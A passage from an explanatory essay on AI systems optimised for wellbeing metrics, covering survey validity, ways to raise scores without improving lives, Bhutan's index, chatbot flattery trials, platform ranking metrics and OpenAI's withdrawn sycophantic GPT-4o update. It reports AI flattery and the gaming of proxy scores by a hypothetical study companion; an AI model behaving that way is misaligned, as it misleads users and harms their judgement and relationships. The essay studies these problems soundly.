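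The same conflict could arise with the study companion. If it gave students a gruelling year followed by an easy last fortnight, their daily ratings might be low but their rating of the year high. The company would have to decide whether experiences or memories count for more, since no aggregation rule can settle that. If the company trained the companion on the yearly rating alone, the companion could raise its score just by improving the last fortnight.

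### Adaptation and lowered expectations

Wellbeing changes slowly, while developers update AI systems quickly. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) lists this mismatch among the main obstacles to designing AI for wellbeing, and it is a good reason to measure wellbeing over longer horizons. But people also adapt to changes, so a measurement taken after three years can miss much of what happened in the first year.

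A small study by Philip Brickman and colleagues (1978) made this idea famous. On a scale from 0 to 5, lottery winners rated their present happiness at 4.0, a comparison group at 3.8, and people paralysed in accidents at 3.0. The study compared different people at a single point in time, so it couldn't show how anyone's happiness had changed. Studies that followed the same people over time suggest that adaptation is real but often incomplete. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) found that Britons who became disabled regained roughly 30% to 50% of the life satisfaction they had lost, depending on how severe the disability was. In Sweden, Erik Lindqvist and colleagues (2020) found that winners of large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later.

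If the study companion led a student to lose a close friendship, and the student's life satisfaction fell by 1 point and then recovered 40% of that drop, a survey three years later would show a loss of 0.6 points. Some of that recovery would be real, because the student would feel better, but the friendship would still be gone. This is a reason to keep the earlier measurements, and perhaps to add up losses over the whole period, as WELLBYs do.

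Adaptive preferences, where people stop wanting what they can't have, are a harder case. The philosopher Jon Elster compared them to the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen gave an example from a health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Sen concluded that people who have learnt to expect little may report few problems. The survey was about health, not life satisfaction, but the same objection applies to any index that takes people's own standards as given.

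### Whether the averages mean anything

The widows and widowers may also have meant different things by "indifferent". Gary King and colleagues (2004) found a way to check for this kind of difference. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in what their government did, and the Chinese respondents reported having more. The researchers also asked everyone to rate how much say invented people had, based on short descriptions. Some of these people plainly had none. Chinese respondents gave the invented people higher ratings than Mexican respondents did, and adjusting for that reversed the ranking of the two countries.

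Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang (2019) raised a deeper objection, which would apply even if everyone used the scale the same way. Answers such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy" have an order, but the data don't show how far apart they are. The table gives invented answers from 100 users of each of two study companions.

| Version | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average, scored 1, 2, 3 | Average, scored 1, 3, 4 |
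|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerer | 20 | 40 | 40 | 2.20 | 3.00 |
| Tutor | 10 | 65 | 25 | 2.15 | 3.05 |

Both scoring schemes respect the order of the answers, but they disagree about which group is happier on average.

The problem would remain even if one group had fewer people at the bottom and more at the top, because people who give the same answer may differ greatly in how happy they are. Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve underneath the answers. Bond and Lang show that the ranking of two averages then depends on the chosen scale unless the two curves have exactly the same spread. For example, let group A have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and group B a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 1.5. Group A is ahead. Now replace every person's happiness h with e^h, which keeps everyone in the same order and fits the same survey answers. The averages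 become

A: e^(1 + 1/2) ≈ 4.5
B: e^(0.9 + 1.5/2) ≈ 5.2

and group B is ahead. Bond and Lang applied transformations of this kind to nine well-known areas of happiness research and reversed the standard result in each.

The replies mostly accept the mathematics and dispute how much it matters. Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik (2020) argue that reversals require people to use the scale very unevenly, as if one step were worth many times another, and that the evidence suggests roughly even use. In German data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the variables they examined. Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer (2023) used response times, since people close to the border between two answers take longer to choose. Their results contradicted the usual assumptions about the underlying curve in some cases, but mostly supported the conclusions researchers had drawn from those assumptions.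 Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2023) recommend adding calibration questions that show how each person uses the scale, and correcting the answers accordingly.

Other researchers point to links between survey answers and behaviour. The OECD notes that people dissatisfied with their job are more likely to leave it, and that dissatisfaction with a marriage predicts divorce. It concludes from more than a decade of research that such survey data are meaningful for outcomes that matter to policy.

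That seems right for finding out which groups are struggling or whether unemployment makes people unhappy. The WELLBY adds and subtracts points, so it also needs the distances between points on the scale to be equal. All this evidence comes from surveys that nobody was trying hard to influence. A link between employees' reported job satisfaction and resignations may not hold once an AI system learns to raise the satisfaction answer.

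### Four ways to raise a score without improving lives

Stray warned in his Partnership on AI post that optimising only for survey answers is likely to fail in predictable ways. At least four of these failures need different checks.

Survey answers can change even when wellbeing doesn't. Angus Deaton (2012) found that when Gallup's interviewers asked Americans about politics first, average life evaluation was about 0.6 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. A transitional question in between removed most of the gap. The OECD reports that people give higher ratings by telephone than in person, and lower ones on the web, although the web effect may be small. So an organisation could raise its score by moving from web forms to phone calls. It could also pressure respondents. In 2008, a recording revealed that staff at Kingston University in London had urged psychology students to inflate their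 answers to the National Student Survey, telling them that a low ranking would make their degrees worth less. That survey measures satisfaction with a course, much like the study companion's first index. Fixed wording and an independent surveyor protect against much of this, but they don't prevent a companion that talks to students every day from influencing their answers beforehand.

**Changing the standard.** A person's wellbeing score can change when they compare their circumstances with something else, even if the circumstances stay the same. In 2001, Norwegian newspapers put tax records online, so that anyone could look up a neighbour's income. Ricardo Perez-Truglia (2020) found that the happiness gap between richer and poorer Norwegians then grew by 29%. Hiding this information would presumably have kept poorer people's scores higher without making them any richer. A study companion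 could similarly raise weak students' scores by telling them that everyone else is struggling too. To test for a shift in standards, surveys can ask people how satisfied they were with life a year ago, as one of the OECD's extended questions does. If a student answered 6 last year but now rates both years 7, perhaps only their standard has changed. Faulty memory could produce the same pattern, so asking people to rate descriptions of invented people is a useful second check.

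A survey's average can change because different people answer, even if nobody's wellbeing has changed. Ori Heffetz and Matthew Rabin (2013) looked at how many calls interviewers had needed to reach each person in a large American survey. Women were happier than men among people who were easy to reach, but less happy than men among those who were hard to reach. Stopping after fewer calls could therefore reverse the survey's conclusion. A company can distort its results in a similar way by surveying only current users. Suppose 1,000 students who use an AI companion have an average life satisfaction of 6. If 200 who score 4 stop using it, the average among the remaining 800 rises to 6.5, although nobody is any happier. The company can prevent this by continuing to survey everyone who started, including those who left, and by treating a falling response rate as a warning.

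**Changing the person's wants.** In the example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice's assistant soothed her worries about her health until she was content to eat badly. Documented attempts to raise a wellbeing index this way are hard to find, partly because the answers would be sincere and would look the same as success. The Singur example suggests that poverty and custom can change people's wants without anyone planning it. More careful surveying won't reveal the problem, so a company would need evidence that doesn't depend on the person's current preferences, such as their health, what they can do unaided, or what they said they wanted before they started using the AI.

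The last of these is also the hardest to judge, because education changes what people want as well. A student who comes to love mathematics may report the same rise in satisfaction as one who gives up on university.

### Bhutan's index and its thresholds

Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index is the best-known national index that combines many such measures. It covers nine equally weighted domains: psychological wellbeing, health, education, time use, culture, governance, community, ecology and living standards. These contain 33 indicators, some self-reported and others closer to matters of fact, such as hours of sleep and years of schooling. Each indicator has a sufficiency threshold. For example, eight hours of sleep a night counts as enough, and a ninth hour adds nothing to the score.

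The calculation starts with individuals. For each person, it adds up the weights of the indicators in which they have enough. Anyone who reaches about 66% counts as happy and contributes a full point, and everyone else contributes their own percentage. The index is the average contribution:

index = share who are happy + share who are not × their average sufficiency

In 2010, 40.9% of people counted as happy, and the others had enough in 56.6% of the weighted indicators on average. The index was therefore 0.409 + 0.591 × 0.566 = 0.743. By 2022 it had risen to 0.781, and 48.1% of people counted as happy.

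The thresholds stop extra income for the rich from making up for missing schooling among the poor, which an ordinary weighted sum would allow. They also remove any reason to push one measure to an extreme. Because there are so many indicators, inflating a single one has little effect. Life satisfaction, for example, has a third of its domain's weight, or 1/27 of the total, so persuading someone to report higher satisfaction can add only about 0.04 to that person's contribution, unless it moves them past the 66% line.

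That threshold is the weak point, because moving someone from 65% to 66% raises their contribution from 0.65 to 1, while moving someone from 20% to 30% raises it by only 0.1. An official who wanted a better score quickly would therefore help people just below the threshold before those with the least. A person's fall from 90% to 70% would not lower the index. The OECD warns about this problem with thresholds in general and advises checking that the whole distribution has moved in the same direction as the share of people beyond the threshold. Bhutan's index makes that check fairly easy, because analysts can break the result down by domain, district and group.

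Someone can also count as happy while falling below the threshold in a third of the indicators, so enough sleep and good governance can still make up for poor health. A study companion that used the same design could pass a student who was learning nothing, as long as the student met the other thresholds.

Bhutan's experience also provides little evidence about whether the index would stay reliable if it were used to train an AI. The country carried out its main surveys in 2010, 2015 and 2022, and a government that sees its score every five to seven years has few chances to learn how to game it.

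## Trials that measured people at once and again later

Measuring again later is only useful if early results don't reliably predict later ones. If students' satisfaction this week reliably showed how they would be doing in six months, the study-companion company could skip the six-month survey. Several recent trials gave people chatbots to talk to and followed the participants for up to four weeks. Early and late results sometimes disagreed, though in one trial the early result was the more negative one. The clearest conflicts were between answers to different questions, some of which people answered on the same day.

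### The same score, minutes and weeks later

The simplest test is to ask people the same questions twice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,302 British adults. The researchers, most of them from the UK government's AI Security Institute, had each person talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. They randomly assigned people to discuss either a hobby or a problem with their health, career or relationships. Everyone answered ten questionnaires about matters such as mood, sleep and anxiety just before the conversation, just after it and two to three weeks later. The researchers combined the answers into one wellbeing score.

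Right after the conversation, the scores of people who had discussed a problem had changed by 0.09 points less than those of the hobby group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, which could easily be due to chance. A same-day index would therefore have given cause for concern about the advice, but an index taken weeks later would not. The later index was probably the better guide, since thinking about a problem for 20 minutes may just be less pleasant than talking about a hobby.

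A layered objective wouldn't automatically have corrected the mistake. If a company added the two differences with equal weights, advice would score −0.09 − 0.02 = −0.11 relative to hobby talk, so the company would still prefer a chatbot that steered people away from their problems. To avoid that, it would have to let the later score override the earlier one. The same-day score also overstated the value of talking about hobbies, which raised wellbeing only briefly.

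Early answers can predict what people will do without predicting whether it will make them happier. People who said straight after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report later that they had. Overall, 75.6% of those who discussed a problem said they had followed advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, and the rate stayed above 60% even for high-stakes advice. However, *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications.

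Later measures also need a comparison group. At the follow-up, Luettgau and colleagues asked participants whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. The gap was just as large in the hobby group, so a company that surveyed only people who had asked for personal advice might have mistaken it for proof of success. About 6–8% of participants moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety, or got clearly worse. These rates were similar whatever participants had discussed, so without a comparison group they could have been mistaken for evidence that personal advice caused harm.

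The trial covered a single conversation, and a filter replaced potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. Because the hobby group also used the chatbot, the results can't show whether either conversation was better than no conversation.

### Flattery and the people in users' lives

Flattery produces a sharper conflict between metrics, sometimes within minutes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, people who got the flattering version rated its replies 0.46 points higher and were 0.61 points more inclined to use it again. They were also about one point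 more convinced they were in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

People gave all these answers right after the conversation, so a company could have noticed the problem without a longer time horizon by asking about something other than the chatbot. Ratings of quality, trust and willingness to return all rose, so neither the separate ratings nor their average would have revealed it.

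Nobody checked whether participants in the experiments later apologised, and the evidence for the "dependence" in the title is trust and a stated intention to return, not months of heavy use. In the live experiment, some participants may also have been right to think they had done nothing wrong. The other two experiments avoided this problem by using imaginary conflicts in which members of an online forum had judged the person to be at fault. In those two, flattery reduced willingness to make amends by 28% and 21%, compared with 10% in the live experiment.

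The choice of comparison probably matters too. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Although Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, this result suggests that their disapproving chatbot may have made people more conciliatory, which would account for part of the difference they found.

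Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people in the United States. One group used no chatbot. The others had 12 conversations about personal matters with a version of GPT-4o that flattered them, stayed neutral or challenged them. After their sessions, users of the flattering version felt better and more understood, found the conversation more helpful and were more inclined to follow its advice. Their sense of being understood grew over the three weeks, although the chatbot kept no memory between sessions.

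The table compares the flattering and neutral groups on broader measures. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of people's scores.

| Measure | Flattering minus neutral (Cohen's d) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to close friends and family | +0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social contact | −0.20 | Yes |
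| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | No |

Satisfaction with social contact averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the flattering group and 5.70 in the neutral group. If scores follow bell curves, a random member of the flattering group has about a 56% chance of being less satisfied than a random member of the neutral group, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The researchers had planned to examine this measure but classed it as exploratory, so the finding needs repeating.

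Even after three weeks, a company would have found the problem only by asking users how satisfying their time with friends was. Emotional wellbeing didn't differ between the three chatbots, so asking users how they felt would have missed it, and so would counting the hours they spent with friends.

The effect might not have needed three weeks to appear. The shift towards asking the AI for advice appeared early and persisted. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single flattering conversation made them expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them (d = 0.18).

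Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the drop in satisfaction to people comparing others with the chatbot. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the flattering group, the gap was only 0.13 points. That group felt about as understood by other people as the neutral group did, but more understood by the chatbot. This explanation relies on correlations within the trial, so it is less certain than the drop itself. The researchers also chose topics where uncritical agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effects might be weaker in everyday use.

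### People who use chatbots more

Flattering chatbots might do more harm to heavy users, but heavy use is hard to study because people choose how much they use a chatbot. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks as they exchanged over 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

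None of the assigned differences had a significant effect. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. An engagement index would have counted some of the people doing worst among the best customers. The four-week measures would have revealed the problem only if the company had broken them down by amount of use, because the averages for the different versions showed no clear sign of it.

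That alarm might have been false, because the researchers assigned the kind of chatbot but not the time people spent with it, and lonely people may have used it more. Surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression have the same problem, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge. A better test would be to ask a random half of heavy users to cut down, then check whether they became less lonely than the rest.

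The lack of a difference between versions is not very reassuring. If the groups were equal in size, about 327 people used each of the three modes. A simple comparison of two such groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, and the drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found was slightly smaller. Everyone in the four-week trial also used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how they would have fared without one.

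### Companions that relieve loneliness

Other research is more favourable to chatbots. Julian De Freitas and colleagues have found that AI companions reduce loneliness. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a similar result for one companion app. Denton and colleagues cite evidence that companions can reduce chronic loneliness among people with moderate social networks, but they also cite work linking sustained use to dependence and severe distress at separation.

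These findings are compatible with the harms of flattery. An AI companion could be much better than having nobody to talk to, even if a flattering version did less good than a neutral one. Someone could also feel less lonely overall but find their friends less satisfying. With such a companion, loneliness scores would improve on the first day, and perhaps for weeks afterwards, without showing the effect on friendships. But a company that measured only satisfaction with friends might withdraw a product that was helping people who had no friends.

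### Using the later answers

These trials compared chatbot versions that researchers had set up in advance, and none trained a chatbot on people's later answers. They are closer to selection or auditing than to training. A company that used such trials to select a version would still have to decide how much the later answers count.

In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 391 people, flattery raised ratings of emotional support by 0.54 standard deviations. If the company weighed this gain equally against the later drop of 0.20 in satisfaction with social contact, the result would still favor flattery by 0.34. The later measure would need more than 2.7 times the weight of the earlier one to reverse the choice. A floor of 5 out of 7 on social satisfaction wouldn't reverse it either, because both versions would meet it.

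Leaving the choice to users probably wouldn't solve the problem. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. These people tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. This is a difficulty for Anderson and colleagues' wellbeing mode, which depends on people opting in.

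Training on the later answers might help, but it could also create new ways to game the score. A chatbot could raise users' satisfaction with their friends by agreeing with users a bit less, as its designers would want. Or it could flatter the friends too, which might raise the score without improving any friendship. The shopping chatbots that Liang and colleagues trained with hindsight had no such option, because they couldn't change the products.

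To compare just two versions on the later measure, a company would also need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.20 standard deviations, and it would have to wait three weeks. By then it might have changed the model. The trials by Luettgau and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues both tested GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and newer chatbots may affect people differently.

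The study companion's life-satisfaction index covers three years, 39 times as long as even the four-week trial. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects of flattery would grow or level off over months or years. If the 0.19-point gap in social satisfaction kept growing at the same rate for three years, it would reach about 10 points, more than a seven-point scale allows. The gap would therefore have to level off or shrink eventually, but nobody knows whether this would be because people learnt to discount the flattery or because they had stopped expecting much from their friends.

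## Deployed products steered by more than one metric

Large online platforms already judge their products by several metrics over several time horizons. Their records show what happens when millions of people use a product and others profit from raising its scores. But the companies chose what to measure, and most of what outsiders know comes from company posts and leaked documents.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes how platforms usually combine metrics over different time horizons, based on a workshop with 18 participants, including staff of seven platforms. The ranking formula uses predictions of immediate responses such as clicks. Teams decide whether to launch a change after an experiment of one or two weeks. They also compare users with a holdout group that doesn't get the new features, typically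 over 6 to 12 months. The top-level metrics are company-wide goals such as revenue and the number of daily users. The short-term metrics therefore steer the ranking directly, while the long-term ones are mostly used for selection and auditing.

Longer tests sometimes reverse the result of shorter ones. Cunningham and colleagues give three examples.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
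| YouTube added watch time to clicks as a goal (2012) | Clicks fell | Retention rose |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above a holdout group's after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group | Most activity up after one month, with about 0.4% more posts seen | Activity down after two years |

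In each case, a company that relied on the early result alone could have made the wrong choice by its own standards. But the later results measure how much people used the product, so they don't show that anyone was better off.

### Google's search adverts

Google has the best-controlled evidence. People who see poor adverts learn to ignore adverts, and a short experiment misses most of this learning. Running the experiment for longer didn't solve the problem, as Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, because the learned effect is small. The direct effect of a change also drifts with the seasons and other updates, and this drift can hide the learned effect.

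Their first solution was to show both groups the same adverts after the experiment ended. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what users had learned, but this meant waiting months for a result. Their second solution added another group, which Google drew afresh each day from people who normally saw the ordinary adverts. Each day, this group and the long-term group saw the same new version, but only the long-term group was used to it. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve.

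Suppose showing fewer adverts cuts clicks by 20% at first, but users eventually become 25% more willing to click. Clicks then return to their old level, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If users adjust exponentially with a time constant of 60 days, clicks are still down 16% after two weeks and about 4% after three months. Anyone judging the change by clicks in a two-week test would reject it, even though it doesn't reduce clicks in the long run.

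Each of Google's studies took about three months, so the team built a surrogate, a model that predicts the long-term effect from early measures of advert quality. Google used the predictions to evaluate changes to its products, and in 2011 it altered its advert auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after they clicked. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile site by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that both users and the business benefited.

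The evidence on learning is strong because the experiments were randomised. The predictive model is less certain, because it relied on few long studies, some of them similar, and the team found changes to the page's design much harder to model. The outcome measured was users' willingness to click on adverts, which matters to Google's revenue. Better adverts served both users and the company, because annoyed users stopped clicking. A study companion that did students' homework might face no such penalty, since the students might keep coming back.

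Hohnhold and colleagues also point out that experiments on users can't capture how advertisers and publishers react. Those reactions mattered a great deal at Facebook.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) announced that Facebook's News Feed would rank posts higher if they came from friends and family or started conversations. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result and presented this as a sacrifice for their wellbeing. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with others. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used internal documents to report another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people would eventually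 leave.

Facebook called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, staff had just over a month to choose the weights. They used a survey of more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful, and experiments on whether people posted more after getting extra likes or comments. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. Metz gives 15 points for replying to an event invitation, while Hagey and Horwitz give 30. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the people were, multiplying them by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers.

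A text comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different words or word fragments. Twenty strangers insulting one another in full sentences therefore added 20 × 30 × 0.3 = 180 points, while a hundred likes added at most 100 before any adjustment for closeness. MSI combined several metrics, but they all counted reactions and didn't measure whether a conversation was friendly.

By the company's own measures, the change mostly worked, slowing the fall in comments and increasing the number of daily users. Sources disagree about time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report that it fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but according to a 2019 internal note cited by Metz, MSI increased the time people spent looking at their feeds. Facebook also found in April 2018 that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that optimising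 for MSI no longer increased visits.

The stated aim of the new ranking was to improve wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2018 survey of 100,000 people in which Facebook found no difference in general wellbeing between those with the new ranking and a six-month holdout group. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of just 0.018 standard deviations, so a large average benefit is unlikely.

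Facebook's own researchers warned that MSI was making the platform angrier. They found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new ranking favoured. Political parties told the researchers that they had changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new ranking. The head of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, complained that his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

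Some of this evidence is weak. The parties were explaining their own behaviour, and BuzzFeed had lost traffic. One outside firm measured a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages in the 15 months after clashes about Catalan independence, but the clashes could have caused the rise. An internal analysis from November 2018 is more direct evidence about incentives. Posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and the analyst found the same pattern at other popular publishers.

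These reports are consistent with the wellbeing survey. People in the holdout group saw posts from the same publishers and parties as everyone else. If MSI led those publishers to write angrier posts, both groups were exposed to them, so comparing the groups would miss the harm. A company testing a study companion would have the same problem if the companion changed how teachers set homework for the whole class.

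Among several fixes, Facebook's staff proposed that the company stop boosting posts that the system expected long chains of users to reshare. The company did this for civic and health information in spring 2020, after early tests showed that it reduced false content. But in effect, no fix could materially reduce MSI. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but, she wrote, would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

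Later that year, Facebook planned to cut the value of the "angry" reaction to zero. It had started at 5 points, like the other emojis, and then dropped to 1.5. Staff had considered 0.5 and asked the communications team which number would be easier to defend publicly. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

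Facebook disputed parts of this account. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares, and that Facebook had tested three versions before launch. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, so the company had a team to find and limit the damage. That is a reasonable defence of revising metrics, but it is less convincing when a revision can be rejected because it lowers the metric being revised.

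### YouTube's satisfaction surveys

YouTube changed its metrics in stages. According to its 2021 post about recommendations, it added watch time in 2012 because clicks were misleading, and views immediately fell by 20%. But people also stayed up late watching videos they later regretted, so YouTube began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime".

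Few people answer such surveys. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that under 2% of questionnaires in its system got a click. YouTube therefore relies on predicted ratings, which it checks against real answers not used in training.

These predictions can be quite poor. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. At that correlation, a video with a predicted rating two standard deviations above average would have an actual rating only 0.4 standard deviations above average. Some of the gap is noise in individual answers, which matters less when a company averages over many viewers. People also tend to give fours and fives, which may be why YouTube once offered a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three kinds of good in between.

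Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe how YouTube later combined its objectives. The system maximises satisfaction over time while keeping secondary objectives above set minimums, so it uses floors. To rank a video, it calculates

score = [chance of a click / (chance of a click + chance of leaving)] × (satisfaction lift + weighted lifts on the other objectives)

The lift is how much more future reward the system expects if the viewer clicks on the video than if they leave the page. Leaving can still bring some future reward, because the viewer may return through another page. Suppose video A has a 10% chance of a click, a 10% chance of making the viewer leave and a lift of 4. Its score is 0.5 × 4 = 2. Video B has a 20% chance of a click, a 5% chance of making the viewer leave and a lift of 3, so it scores 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and ranks higher.

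YouTube's newer system enforces the floors by changing the weights. When YouTube used fixed weights, adding a feature or altering the model upset the balance between objectives, and engineers often had to search for new weights. As the theory suggests, the weights that satisfy a floor depend on the available options, so the newer system keeps recalculating them. Using videos it promoted at random, it looks for weights that disturb the main objective as little as possible while keeping the overall score's correlation with each secondary objective above a floor. That correlation is with immediate rewards, so the outcome itself could still decline.

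"Long-term" also has a limited meaning here, because the system trained on the past few days of behaviour and the live experiments lasted weeks. The experiments carefully measured YouTube's own proxy for satisfaction. The first version, which still used fixed weights, raised that metric by 0.21% (95% interval 0.04 to 0.38), and a better model of when viewers leave added 0.66%.

Cristos Goodrow, who ran YouTube's recommendation system, told creators that satisfaction was the most important thing "after responsibility" (Tubefilter, 2021). YouTube demotes videos it classifies as borderline, such as those claiming that the Earth is flat, even if they delight viewers. It classifies them using a model trained on human evaluators' judgements. This resembles a gate, with the primary judgement coming from someone other than the user. YouTube says that after it began demoting borderline videos in 2019,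 Americans spent 70% less time watching those recommended to them from channels they didn't subscribe to. This shows that the company could reduce exposure, but it doesn't measure what viewers came to believe.

Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report*, an outside check on YouTube's recommendations, is hard to interpret. Between July 2020 and May 2021, volunteers flagged 3,362 videos they regretted watching, and 71% of their reports concerned videos that YouTube had recommended. If recommendations also accounted for 71% of what the volunteers watched, the volunteers were no more likely to regret recommended videos than other videos.

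### What Twitter users said they wanted

In 2023, Twitter ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of whether this ranking matched what people wanted, using 806 American users recruited in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers added the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed, mixed the two sets and asked the person about each tweet.

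| Measure | Engagement ranking minus latest tweets (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Ten engagement metrics therefore failed to reveal that people disliked the political tweets they were getting. A single direct question did.

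Milli and colleagues then simulated a ranking based on that question. They scored each person's roughly twenty tweets as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. The result was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's ranking. But almost all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about their opponents were not significantly better than under Twitter's ranking.

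So stated preference is also a proxy, and here it didn't capture exposure to opposing views. Readers could give each of the twenty tweets only one of three scores, so many tweets tied, and the researchers had originally broken ties at random. When they instead used hostility as a second metric, only to rank the less hostile tweet higher in a tie, hostile content fell sharply without increasing people's exposure to their own side.

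The simulation chose from a small pool of tweets, about half of them already selected for engagement. A platform with more to choose from could perhaps have found civil tweets from the other side that readers would have welcomed. Every answer also came from a single session, and no system had yet learned to raise the "yes" score.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because the update flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an unusually full explanation.

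OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. These measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting flattery.

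Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but changes that don't reinforce flattery on their own can do so together. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 1.5 points lower than an honest one, and each of two changes raises the flattering reply's score by 1 point. With either change alone, the flattering reply still scores 0.5 points lower, but with both it scores 0.5 points higher, and training starts to reinforce it.

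The finished model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged flattery, and the release process included no test for it. OpenAI released the model because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, concluded by Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

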